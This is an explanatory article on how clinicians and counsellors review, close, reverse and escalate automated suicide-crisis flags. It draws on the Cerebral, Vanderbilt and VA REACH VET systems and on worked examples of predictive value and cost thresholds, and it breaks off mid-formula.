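# Human override and escalation in AI-assisted crisis triage

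## What it means to close or escalate an automated crisis flag

Crisis lines, clinics, schools and chatbot companies use software to search messages, calls and medical records for signs that someone may be close to a suicide attempt. A flag is the software's classification of a message, call or patient as a possible crisis. The person who reviews the flag, often a clinician or a trained counsellor, may act on it, close it, or escalate the case to a more senior colleague or an emergency service. An override is any human decision that departs from the software's classification. For example, a counsellor might close a flag because the texter was quoting a song, or treat a message as urgent when the software didn't flag it.

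In a hypothetical case, a patient of an online clinic writes to his therapist at ten in the evening: "I can't do this any more. After tonight I'm done." The therapist has gone home. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags the message as a likely crisis and sends it to the clinician on duty, who has never met the patient. His record shows that he works night shifts, has talked for weeks about quitting, and attempted suicide four years ago. He may mean that he is leaving his job or that he intends to kill himself. With other flags waiting, the clinician can close this one, write back to ask what he means, or pass the case to a supervisor who has the authority to send someone to his home.

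Her problem is triage, which means sorting people by urgency when there are fewer responders than people asking for help. In 2020 the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, an American crisis service, responded to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts, according to figures cited by Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. Many platforms take messages in order of arrival, so an urgent one can sit behind a dozen routine ones. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, instead uses an algorithm to rank its queue by severity, as its founder Nancy Lublin explained in an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020). Moving one person forward in the queue moves others back, so a false flag makes somebody else wait longer, even if the person it concerns never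 hears of it.

### Two kinds of classification

Some classifiers judge what a person has just written or said. Swaminathan and colleagues built one for Cerebral, an American telehealth company, to detect patients' chat messages that suggested suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. The same approach can work on speech. *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers* looked for signs of risk in the sound of callers' voices, using 525 recorded calls to a hotline in northwest China. A clinician reviewing this kind of flag can read the words or listen to the call that triggered it, and can ask the person what they meant.

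Other classifiers use health records, rather than a person's recent words, to estimate the chance that a patient will attempt suicide in the coming weeks. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one such model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The model runs when a patient checks in for a neurology appointment. It uses diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the probability of an attempt within 30 days, and it flags anyone at 2% or above. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that covers the 90 days after a mental health visit. Health systems that piloted it flagged patients by rank instead of by a fixed probability. One flagged the 5% of patients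 at highest risk, and another flagged the top 2.5%.

A flag based on a patient's records is harder to check. The patient may have come in about a tremor and said nothing about suicide, and a reassuring answer today does not disprove an estimate of risk over the next month. In the pilot at Kaiser Permanente Washington, clinicians were encouraged to ask flagged patients a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, even if those patients had already denied such thoughts on a depression questionnaire.

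The meaning of overriding such a flag is also less clear. The flagged patients in the Vanderbilt trial had an average predicted risk of a little over 3%, so by the model's estimate about 97 in 100 would not attempt suicide that month. A clinician's conclusion that her patient will probably not attempt suicide this month is therefore consistent with the model's estimate. She can still dispute whether the risk is high enough to justify a conversation.

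The two methods can give different results for the same patient. The night-shift worker's past suicide attempt might raise his record-based score in a week when he writes only about appointments, and a patient with an unremarkable record can send an alarming message.

### Dismissing, closing, reversing and escalating

"Override" is too broad a term for crisis flags, because a clinician who clears a warning from the screen may have done any of several things. Writers on medical software often use the word for any warning that a clinician does not follow. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer funded by the US government, uses it this way.

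Dismissing a flag removes the prompt from the screen without changing the classification or responding to it. In one arm of the Vanderbilt trial, a pop-up window appeared together with a small icon in the patient's summary panel. Dismissing the pop-up hid it but left the icon in place, and the patient's risk score stayed the same even if the clinician disagreed with it.

Closing a flag records that someone has reviewed it and that it needs no further crisis action. The clinician on duty might close the night-shift worker's flag after he explains by phone that he is leaving his job. She might also close it if he had been in real danger and a colleague had already taken him to hospital, so a closed flag may well have been correct.

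Reversing a flag means changing the message's classification from crisis to non-crisis, or from non-crisis to crisis. At Cerebral, each flagged message had two buttons, "appropriately flagged" and "inappropriately flagged". When a specialist pressed "inappropriately flagged", the system marked the message as a false alarm and stored that label for measuring and retraining the model. The same click counted as the moment of triage, so reversing and closing happened together. Changing a message from non-crisis to crisis took more work. Support staff who noticed a crisis the model had missed raised it with a specialist, who logged the miss in a spreadsheet.

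Escalating a case means passing it to someone with more authority or to a stronger response, whether or not the software flagged it. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) describe how this works at Crisis Text Line. The counsellor asks about suicidal thoughts, then a plan, then access to means, then whether the texter intends to act within 48 hours. If the counsellor judges the risk to be high, a supervisor becomes involved. The supervisor considers whether the texter is in immediate danger and unable to make a safety plan or calm down, and may then contact local emergency services. Because escalation depends on the counsellor's questions, a texter whom the algorithm ranked low can still reach the supervisor.

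These distinctions matter to anyone who later reviews the log. An auditor who counts dismissed pop-ups learns very little about how often clinicians disagreed with the software, because a dismissal may only mean that a clinician cleared the screen.

### Right and wrong flags

Whether a flag was right depends on the person's actual state, which gives four possible outcomes. The table continues the invented case, where a crisis means the man is in danger of suicide that night.

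| | He is in crisis | He is not in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **The software flags his message** | True positive: he was saying goodbye | False positive: he was quitting his job |
| **The software does not flag his message** | False negative: he was saying goodbye in words that the software did not pick up | True negative: he was moving an appointment |

Automated crisis flags produce both false positives and false negatives. When Crisis Text Line launched in 2013, its software flagged any conversation whose opening messages contained one of 50 words. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the software classed the message "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" as imminent risk because it contained the word "suicidal". The texter may still have needed support, since a false positive is someone who does not meet the definition of a crisis, and that person can be very unwell.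 At Cerebral, a word filter screened messages before the model scored them. It treated a few messages from people in real crisis as harmless because they used phrases missing from its list, such as "tired of being alive".

A false negative can also occur when the software works correctly. If the classifier flags a real crisis and the clinician wrongly closes the flag, the person is no better off than someone the software missed.

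Using the table requires knowing whether a flag was correct. Researchers judge this against a reference standard, which may be a reviewer's label, suicidal thoughts, an attempt or a death. The Cerebral team asked whether a message warranted a specialist's further attention, and they counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help" as crises. The night-shift worker's message is a true positive by that standard, even if he only meant to resign. The Vanderbilt model estimates the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, so a flag on him would be a false positive unless he made an attempt in that time. At Cerebral, the labels for flagged messages came from the specialists' own button presses, so a real crisis that a specialist mistakenly dismissed would have counted as a false positive against the model.

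Once researchers have settled on a standard, they can describe a classifier with a few proportions:

- Sensitivity is the share of real crises that it flags.
- Specificity is the share of non-crises that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are real crises.

A manager who wants to know what share of crises the software misses needs its sensitivity, while a clinician reviewing a single flag needs the PPV. The PPV depends heavily on how common crises are among everyone screened (the base rate). Of the 102,471 messages that Cerebral's patients sent in October 2022, about 0.55% were crises. When crises are that rare, a classifier with high sensitivity and high specificity can still raise many false flags.

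### Why the two mistakes are unequal

Closing a true flag can leave someone in danger without help, and the mistake tends to stay hidden because closing removes the case from the review list. The harm depends on what other safeguards the person has. Low and colleagues point out that at Crisis Text Line the conversation with a counsellor continues even if a model misses the danger, which makes a miss less harmful. A man who has written to an absent therapist has no such protection until somebody opens the message in the morning.

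When a reviewer keeps a false flag open, the mistake usually comes to light because someone then talks to the person. The harm depends on how far the case has gone by then. If a specialist reads the message and telephones, she loses a few minutes and the person gets an unexpected call. The harm is greater at later stages. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* reports that helpline staff had to break their service's own confidentiality policy to send help. Police often become involved when people in the United States call 911 about a mental health crisis, and *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (2025) lists arrests, injuries and shootings among the results. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, people who had entered crisis care involuntarily described police who ranged from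 hostile to kind. The case against compulsory risk software in emergency departments, as set out in Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026), includes needless involuntary hospitalisation, stigma and the loss of patients' trust.

Yarborough and colleagues interviewed 62 people at three American health systems, and 42 reacted favourably at first to the idea of risk models. Thirteen feared that a high score could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment or to legal trouble, and some of those had already been through an involuntary hospital stay or a police welfare check. A few interviewees thought that people might hide things from their clinicians to avoid unwanted treatment. If they are right, an unnecessary intervention can make a later crisis harder to detect.

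Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would be willing to review to avoid missing one crisis, and after discussion the group settled on 20. This ratio implies a threshold for flagging messages. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed crisis as a loss of 20. If *p* is the probability that a message is a real crisis, leaving it unflagged has an expected loss of 20 × *p*, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Above that threshold, flagging has the lower expected loss, even though a message just over it is almost 20 times as likely to be harmless as to be a real crisis.

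That ratio suits the decision to show a message to a specialist, where a mistake wastes a little reading time, but not the decision to send the police. Suppose a needless police visit is half as bad as a missed crisis, and suppose, generously, that a visit always averts the harm when the crisis is real. The same calculation then favours a visit only when *p* exceeds one third. The true ratio is a matter of judgement, and the six people whom the Cerebral team surveyed included no patients, who bear most of the harm from a needless visit. Still, a service can sensibly flag messages on slight evidence and demand much stronger evidence before it escalates, because a needless escalation does more harm than a needless flag.

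Reviewers sometimes skip this weighing. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output, or its lack of output, when an independent check would have shown it to be wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows bad advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts because most earlier ones were not useful. PSNet warns that clinicians then ignore critical alerts along with trivial ones.

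## How a flag reaches a clinician and what the clinician can do with it

Whether a reviewer weighs a flag or clears it by habit depends partly on how much of the evidence her screen shows, which buttons it offers, and what happens if she does nothing. Researchers and government auditors have described three American systems in enough detail to trace a flag from the data to the clinician's response. The figures for the message detector at Cerebral and the pop-up trial at Vanderbilt come from 2022 and early 2023, so they are not current. The suicide-risk programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run since 2017 and switched to a new model in 2025.

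### Cerebral: a message and two buttons

Cerebral's patients use the company's chat to move appointments and ask about medication, and some use it to ask for help in a crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues' system, Crisis Message Detector-1, used only the text of a single message, so the night-shift worker's suicide attempt four years ago would not have affected his score.

A word filter first screened each message for 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". Only 9,795 of the 102,471 messages in October 2022 contained any of them, and the filter set the rest aside.

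A logistic regression then scored the remaining messages. It gives each word or short phrase a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The team had fitted the weights on 1,202 hand-labelled messages. Every ten minutes a script collected the latest messages, scored them and posted the likely crises to a channel that Cerebral's crisis specialists watched in Slack, a workplace chat program.

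The post showed the specialist the patient's words, the time of the message and a link to the patient's chart. She could mark the flag as right or wrong with the two buttons below, but they didn't record what she did for the patient, such as calling or sending help. The study didn't follow patients any further, and Swaminathan and colleagues left the effect on hospital admissions and emergency visits to future work.

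The daily median time from a patient's message to the Slack post was between 8 and 11 minutes, and the median specialist pressed a button within a minute of the post. The daily median time from message to button press was between 8 and 13 minutes. Most of that delay probably came from the ten-minute schedule, since the specialists added so little time.

Before the system, responses to chat messages took over 9 hours on average, according to an internal analysis at Cerebral. The response time with the system is a median, however, and a few messages left unread over a weekend can raise an average a great deal while barely changing a median. Timing also stopped when the specialist pressed a button, which may have been some time before anyone spoke to the patient. The gain was probably still large, but these two numbers are not enough to determine its size.

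A clinician can read a chat message in a minute but can hardly open a chart and find an old suicide attempt in that time, so many of these decisions probably rested on the wording of the message alone.

### How far to trust Cerebral's accuracy figures

Swaminathan and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 97.5%, a specificity of 97.0% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 66%, so about one in three flags was a false alarm. Daily PPV ranged from 48% to 85%. These are good results for a simple model, but several of the published numbers require careful interpretation.

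The specificity can only apply to the 9,795 messages that got past the filter. If the system had wrongly flagged 3% of all harmless messages that month, it would have raised about 3,000 false flags, and only one flag in seven would have marked a real crisis. Across all messages, including those the filter set aside, the specificity was about 99.7%.

The system's sensitivity depends on how many crises the filter missed, and the paper gives two counts. Its table of messages lists 28 crises among the messages the filter set aside, while its analysis of failures covers 17 missed crises, 4 of them missed by the filter. The system caught about 97% of known crises if the filter missed 4, and about 93% if it missed 28.

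Both percentages are probably too high, because the team assumed an unflagged message was harmless unless staff reported otherwise. Cerebral's policy required staff to pass every crisis message to the specialists, and the team expected them to miss few. But any unflagged crisis message that staff did not recognise was counted as a correct decision not to flag.

The paper's published cutoff of 1% also seems inconsistent with its results. It is well below the 4.8% that the team's 20-to-1 cost ratio implies for a well-calibrated model. Half of the harmless messages that the model scored in October had a predicted probability above 1.9%, so a 1% cutoff would have flagged more than half of them, but the reported specificity implies that only 3% were flagged. Either the live system used a higher cutoff or one of the figures is wrong.

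An earlier test on 481 stored messages had gone much worse. The model flagged 99% of the crises but also 88% of the non-crises. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to the choice of messages, since about half of the labelled set came from patients within a week of a recorded crisis, whose harmless messages can sound a lot like dangerous ones. A different cutoff may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the model also did worse on a measure that doesn't depend on a cutoff. Given one crisis message and one harmless message, it scored the crisis message higher 82% of the time in the stored set, compared with 98% in October. So the software was good at separating despair from appointment requests but noticeably weaker with patients already close to a crisis, and the specialist had to sort more of those patients' messages herself.

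When a clinician marked a message "inappropriately flagged", that decision was final. The team read through the missed crises to find phrases for the filter but never re-examined the false positives. The hand-labelled messages had gone through a stricter process, in which three trained labellers agreed on about 93% of a sample of 300 and crisis specialists settled the rest. Since trained labellers disagreed on about one message in 14, some of the clinicians' live decisions were probably wrong too. A model retrained on those labels would become less likely to flag similar messages.

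### Vanderbilt: a pop-up or an icon

Cerebral's crisis flags went to specialists whose job was to review them. In the trial that Walsh and colleagues ran at Vanderbilt, the flags went to 71 clinicians in clinics that treated conditions such as tremors and memory loss and didn't routinely screen patients for suicide risk. Most of the clinicians were neurologists or doctors in training, and five were psychologists.

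Between August 2022 and February 2023, the model scored 7,732 visits, and 596 of them (8%) reached the 2% threshold. The records system randomly assigned each flagged visit to show either the pop-up and the icon or the icon alone. The icon was labeled "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over it opened the same window with the same choices as the pop-up. The two groups therefore differed only in whether the window opened automatically or the clinician had to open it.

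From the window, the clinician could choose to assess the patient with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, or with another method. She could record the answers on a form that the researchers had built because clinicians asked for one during the design sessions. She could also type a comment or do nothing, and the researchers treated doing nothing as a legitimate response. They obtained permission to run the trial without asking for consent, partly because a clinician might have good grounds to disagree with the flag, and a consent form would have raised the subject of suicide.

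| | Pop-up and icon | Icon alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Record contains an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Clinician left a comment | 27 (9%) | 13 (4%) |

The pop-up made clinicians about eleven times as likely to choose an assessment. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but 18 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of rates when an outcome is common.

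The trial's main outcome was whether clinicians chose to assess the patient when the pop-up appeared, which is weaker evidence than a conversation with the patient. Clinicians chose to assess after 121 pop-ups, but in 58 of those cases the record contains no assessment. Some may have asked the questions without writing anything down, while others may have run out of time or clicked the option just to get back to the chart. The 22% figure is the safer estimate of how often a pop-up led to an assessment. Clinicians who acted on the icon alone documented an assessment for 11 of their 12 decisions, perhaps because someone who opens an icon unprompted already intends to follow up.

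The icon may have had no effect at all. A year earlier, when there were no flags, the same clinics documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk, twice the rate with the icon. This comparison wasn't randomised, and the researchers identified the earlier assessments by searching old notes for phrases that suggested one, so it doesn't establish that the icon made matters worse. Still, it gives hospitals little reason to expect much from an icon that clinicians can overlook.

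Clinicians left 40 comments. In 32, they noted whether they had screened the patient or that the screen was negative. In four, they called the alert inappropriate for the patient, and in two, they said they had put off the screening. The four comments calling the alert inappropriate are the only explicit disagreements from 463 flagged visits in which nobody chose to assess the patient. The true number of disagreements may be much higher, since the system never prompted anyone for a reason.

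The records showed no suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in either group within 30 days of these visits. The model's average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so about 19 of the 561 patients should have attempted suicide in that time. The assessments can't explain the difference, because clinicians chose to assess in fewer than a quarter of the visits. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals after an attempt, which Vanderbilt's records would not show. But nearly all of the 19 would have to be missing from the records, so the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin. Walsh and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect any effect on attempts or deaths.

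### REACH VET: a monthly list and a required response

A neurologist at Vanderbilt could ignore a flag without giving a reason. The VA's programme, Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment (REACH VET), requires somebody to respond the first time a patient appears on its list. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the programme's rules.

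Each month VA staff run the model on the health records of patients who have used VA care in the past two years. The original version used 61 variables, including past suicide attempts, psychiatric diagnoses, certain prescriptions and recent emergency visits. Patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk at each medical centre go on a list. The lists named about 6,800 people a month nationwide in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. At the seven centres GAO studied, the lists for June 2021 held between 16 and 46 names.

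Flagging a fixed share of patients keeps the workload predictable, but it also means the length of the list doesn't show how much danger patients are in. A centre whose patients all became safer would still have to list its top 0.1%.

A coordinator at each centre opens the list on an internal dashboard and chooses a clinician for each veteran. This is the mental health clinician for veterans already in mental health treatment, and usually the primary care doctor or a member of the mental health staff for others. The coordinator notifies that clinician and writes a note in the veteran's record, all within a week.

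The clinician has the following week to review the record, contact the veteran and write a note of her own. She checks the record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments or an unused specialist service that might help. She then tells the veteran that the model has identified a raised statistical risk, discusses what more the VA could offer and asks what would help. Matthew Miller, who led suicide prevention at the VA, said in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that these conversations have no script. The options described in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* include more frequent communication and a safety plan, which a patient and clinician draw up together for use in a crisis.

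She therefore has wide discretion over treatment, but none of the steps GAO lists lets her change a veteran's score or take him off the list. Even if she concludes after a long talk that he is safe, the model may well list him again next month, because the two years of records it uses will have hardly changed.

Between February 2017 and June 2021, the model produced 351,234 flags for 98,814 veterans, so 72% of the flags were for someone it had already flagged. It flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each.

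The rules for a repeat flag are much looser. The coordinator usually sends another note to the clinician, who decides from the record whether to contact the veteran again. The clinician doesn't have to document anything unless the veteran's care needs to change. This spares patients a monthly call about the same statistic, but it also lets clinicians do nothing about nearly three-quarters of flags and record no reason. Evan Carey, acting director of the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, told a House hearing in September 2025 that a person either contacts the veteran or first decides whether contact is necessary. The second option matches GAO's account of repeat flags.

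### What the VA's completion figures measure

VA managers use the dashboard to check whether staff have carried out each step, as inferred from the notes in patients' records. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a slide presentation by VA researcher McCarthy, gives the results for three dates.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
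| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Outreach attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of flagged veterans whom a clinician actually reached. It rose from about a third in March 2017 to 88% in September 2021, a large improvement for a health system with about 140 medical centres. A note in the record shows that someone completed a step, but the dashboard counts a hurried review of a veteran's care the same as a careful one. Some suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who didn't respond.

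VA staff can place their own high-risk warning, their highest risk category, in a patient's record separately from the model. These warnings provide some indirect evidence of what clinicians concluded about the patients it flagged. Of the 98,814 veterans the model flagged, 74,888 had no such warning beforehand, and only 5,438 of them, about 7%, received one afterwards.

They may still have found the flag useful, since a raised statistical risk can justify better care for someone in no immediate danger. An official at one centre told GAO that the model had flagged newly diagnosed cancer patients because of their many hospital stays. These patients were coming in for medical treatment but had no contact with mental health staff, and the official thought they were the veterans REACH VET could help most.

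Such cases seem to be a minority. Officials at all seven centres told GAO that they already knew most of the veterans on their lists, who were in treatment before the model flagged them. The VA's unpublished evaluations suggested the same, and the department planned a pilot to direct outreach to high-risk patients who were becoming less engaged in care. A flag gives a psychiatrist an obvious reason to call a patient who has stopped coming to appointments, but little to act on if she already sees him every week.

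The list is also far too short to be the VA's main safeguard. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, the original model did not flag about 98% of the patients who died by suicide. The VA therefore runs it alongside routine screening questions and its crisis line. McCarthy reports that the programme was associated with fewer recorded suicide attempts but was not significantly associated with deaths.

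### The 2025 model

The VA replaced the original algorithm in June 2025. The new version, REACH VET 2.0, uses 650 predictors instead of 61, and its developers built it on data from more than 7 million veterans between 2016 and 2019, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. The newest data were therefore about six years old when the VA began using it. The laboratory says that the new version, which combines the predictions of several models, finds more of the patients at risk and performs equitably across demographic groups.

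Some of the changes respond to a 2024 investigation by The Fuller Project, a newsroom that reports on women. It found that the old model treated being a white man as a stronger sign of risk than factors that mainly affect women. The model raised the scores of divorced and widowed men, had no equivalent for any group of women, and left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new model includes both factors and drops race and ethnicity.

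Adding a variable to a model helps only patients whose records contain it. One in three women veterans tells a VA clinician that she experienced sexual trauma in the military, but anonymous surveys suggest that the real share may be more than two in three. If so, the new model has no record of the trauma for about half of the women who experienced it, and their clinicians will get no prompt from this variable to ask about it.

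The update changed the list more than the work that follows a flag. Accounts from late 2025 describe the same dashboard, coordinators and duty to contact the veteran and plan for his safety. The main difference for the clinician may be that a flag is now harder to explain. A veteran who hears that a computer has placed him at high risk may reasonably ask why, and no one can go through 650 predictors in a telephone call.

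### Flags from surveys and clinical notes

The VA's customer survey system, VSignals, also uses AI to look for signs of crisis in veterans' answers to questions about VA services, and passes worrying answers to suicide prevention or housing staff. John Boerstler, the department's chief experience officer until September 2024, said in Nextgov's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* that the system uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pick out the relevant terms.

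He also credited the alerts with saving around 5,000 lives, but a count of alerts isn't enough to support that claim. Most people who write something alarming in a survey would have survived without a call, so an estimate of lives saved would have to compare the veterans who were contacted with similar veterans who weren't.

Whoever follows up on a survey comment can read the veteran's own words, as at Cerebral. But a veteran who filled in a customer service survey may not expect a call about suicide, so the caller needs to open with some care.

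Another VA tool, still in development when the department listed it in December 2024, would search clinicians' notes for a combination of risk factors. It would alert a mental health clinician, who would read the notes that led to the flag before deciding what to do. The clinician could then see if the flag was based on a misread sentence or on outdated information.

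## Why many flags are false and what missing a crisis costs

A misread sentence or an outdated record can cause a false flag, but most false flags arise because crises are rare. Even a small error rate among the many people who are safe can produce more false flags than true ones.

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are real crises, follows from the classifier's sensitivity and specificity and from the base rate:

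PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign is the share of people screened who are in crisis and get a flag. The part in square brackets adds the share who get a flag but are not in crisis.

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% are in crisis. It flags 90 of the 100 people in crisis, but also 990 (10%) of the 9,900 who are not. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 8.3%. A Psychiatric Times argument against compulsory risk software is based partly on this example.

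Suicide deaths are much rarer, at about one per 10,000 people in the general population each year. Among a million people, the same classifier would flag 90 of the 100 who die by suicide and 99,990 who do not. The PPV falls to 0.09%, or about 1,100 false flags for each true one, although the classifier is just as accurate.

### How accurate the record-based models are

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models flagged about 45% of those who later died by suicide and about 5% of those who did not. The results for self-harm were almost the same.

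The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is how many times more likely a flag is for someone who has the outcome than for someone who does not. For suicide the ratio was 9.9, slightly better than the 9 of the imaginary classifier above. Flags from the real models are therefore about as trustworthy as those in the example, but the models miss more than half of the deaths.

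The table uses a likelihood ratio of 10 and the one-year rates that Spittal and colleagues took from earlier research.

| Outcome and group | Base rate | PPV | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20 |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 5 |
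| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 1.4 |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 0.5 |

A hospital can raise the PPV by screening only high-risk patients, but a PPV based on one-year rates is too high for discharge decisions, when staff need to know the risk over the next few days or weeks. Only 2.1% of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital return to hospital after self-harm within four weeks, and at that rate the PPV drops from 41% to about 18%.

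Some published PPVs are far higher because of how researchers chose their participants. In a case-control study, they compare people who have already attempted suicide with people who haven't, often in similar numbers. In a Turkish study among the 53, Cansel and colleagues (2023) reported results that give a PPV of about 84% in a sample where 45% had attempted suicide. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 2.1%, the PPV would be about 12%.

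### Why Cerebral's flags were more often right

The message detector at Cerebral did much better, with a PPV of about two in three. Its task was easier, because a message about wanting to die is direct evidence of a present crisis, whereas a record of old diagnoses is weak evidence of a crisis next month.

In October 2022, 9,795 messages passed the word filter, and 529 of them were crises. At 97% sensitivity, the model would flag about 513 of the 529. At 97% specificity, it would also flag 3% of the other 9,266 messages, or about 278. The total would be about 791 flags in the month, or about 26 a day, of which about 9 would be false.

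The filter also helped by raising the base rate from 0.55% of all messages to 5.4% of those the model scored. A filter like this is an easy way to raise the PPV, but the model won't score any crises that the filter wrongly sets aside.

### How many false alarms a missed crisis is worth

Nine false flags a day may be too many or too few, depending on what it costs to miss a crisis. Cerebral's ratio of 20 false alarms to one missed crisis is one possible answer, and every such ratio implies a threshold. If *p* is the probability that a message is a real crisis, C_fp the cost of a false alarm and C_fn the cost of a missed crisis, flagging is the better choice when leaving the message unflagged has the higher expected cost:

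*p* × C_fn > (1 − *p*) × C_fp

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the cost of a false flag to the cost of a missed crisis, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a life. Cerebral's ratio gives a cutoff of 0.048, whereas the published cutoff of 0.01 would correspond to a ratio of 1 to 99.

The formula works only if the model's scores are real probabilities. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the messages that score 5% are crises. Swaminathan and colleagues looked for the cutoff with the lowest total cost instead of using the formula's 0.048. They didn't explain why their cutoff was so much lower than 0.048, but poor calibration is the likely reason.

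Their test on 481 stored messages supports this. The reported rates imply that about 40 of those messages scored below 1% and that two of the 40 were crises. The real risk for messages scored below 1% was therefore around 5%, almost exactly the threshold that the 1-to-20 ratio requires. Two messages are very thin evidence, but the calibration slope was 0.48, and a slope below the ideal of 1 also indicates that a model's low scores are too low and its high scores too high.

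In live use, the model's scores were instead too high, because about 32% of the messages used to build it were crises, compared with 5.4% of those it scored in October. The calibration figures for that month imply that a message with a real risk of 4.8% would have scored about 17%, so a cutoff of 17% would have matched the team's ratio. Swaminathan and colleagues considered inflated scores acceptable because they add false alarms, not missed crises.

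A service that copies a cutoff from its test data may therefore be weighing missed crises against false flags in a ratio that nobody chose. The remedy is to recalibrate the scores, adjusting them to the rate of crises in live use, but developers seldom do so. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, found that developers had recalibrated only one of the 41 models for which they had artificially raised the share of cases in the data.

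Cerebral's PPV of 66% was compatible with a threshold of 4.8% because the PPV is an average over all flags, while the threshold applies to the least certain message that still gets one. The PPV may even have been higher than it needed to be. The model missed about 16 of the 529 crises. By the team's own ratio of 20 to 1, those misses were as bad as 320 false alarms, more than the 278 the model raised. Catching all 16 would have been worth another ten false flags a day.

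### Three classifiers and the same conversations

Changing the classifier can alter the number of flags as much as changing the cutoff. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) used three commercial language models, with the same instructions, to classify whether a simulated conversation showed a crisis at each of 3,000 chatbot messages. The conversations covered mental health, companionship and coaching. OpenAI's model flagged 10.7% of the messages, Google's 12.0% and Anthropic's 16.2%. All three classifications matched on about 93% of messages, but a service that switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's would have had about 50% more flags to review.

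A psychologist also rated 173 of the messages and flagged 12. The last column below is the number of false alarms plus 20 for each missed crisis.

| Model | Psychologist's 12 crises flagged | Other messages flagged | PPV | Cost at 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-5.4-mini | 9 | 5 | 64% | 65 |
| Google gemini-2.5-flash | 9 | 8 | 53% | 68 |
| Anthropic claude-sonnet-4-6 | 10 | 15 | 40% | 55 |

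Anthropic's model had the lowest PPV but also the lowest cost. It caught one more crisis than OpenAI's model and raised ten more false alarms, and the cost measure gave the extra crisis more weight than those ten false alarms. If a missed crisis counted as fewer than ten false alarms, OpenAI's model would have the lower cost. A buyer who compared the models on PPV alone would miss this tradeoff.

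The ranking depends on a single message, so a service can't rely on it to choose which model to buy. The only human rater, a psychologist, had helped design the test, and the scenarios were written to escalate, which makes crises more common than in ordinary chat. The difference in flagging rates is stronger evidence because it comes from all 3,000 messages and doesn't depend on the psychologist being right.

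### Crises lost in review

A classifier's sensitivity doesn't count the true flags that reviewers wrongly close. The sensitivity of the whole system is

classifier sensitivity × (1 − share of true flags wrongly closed)

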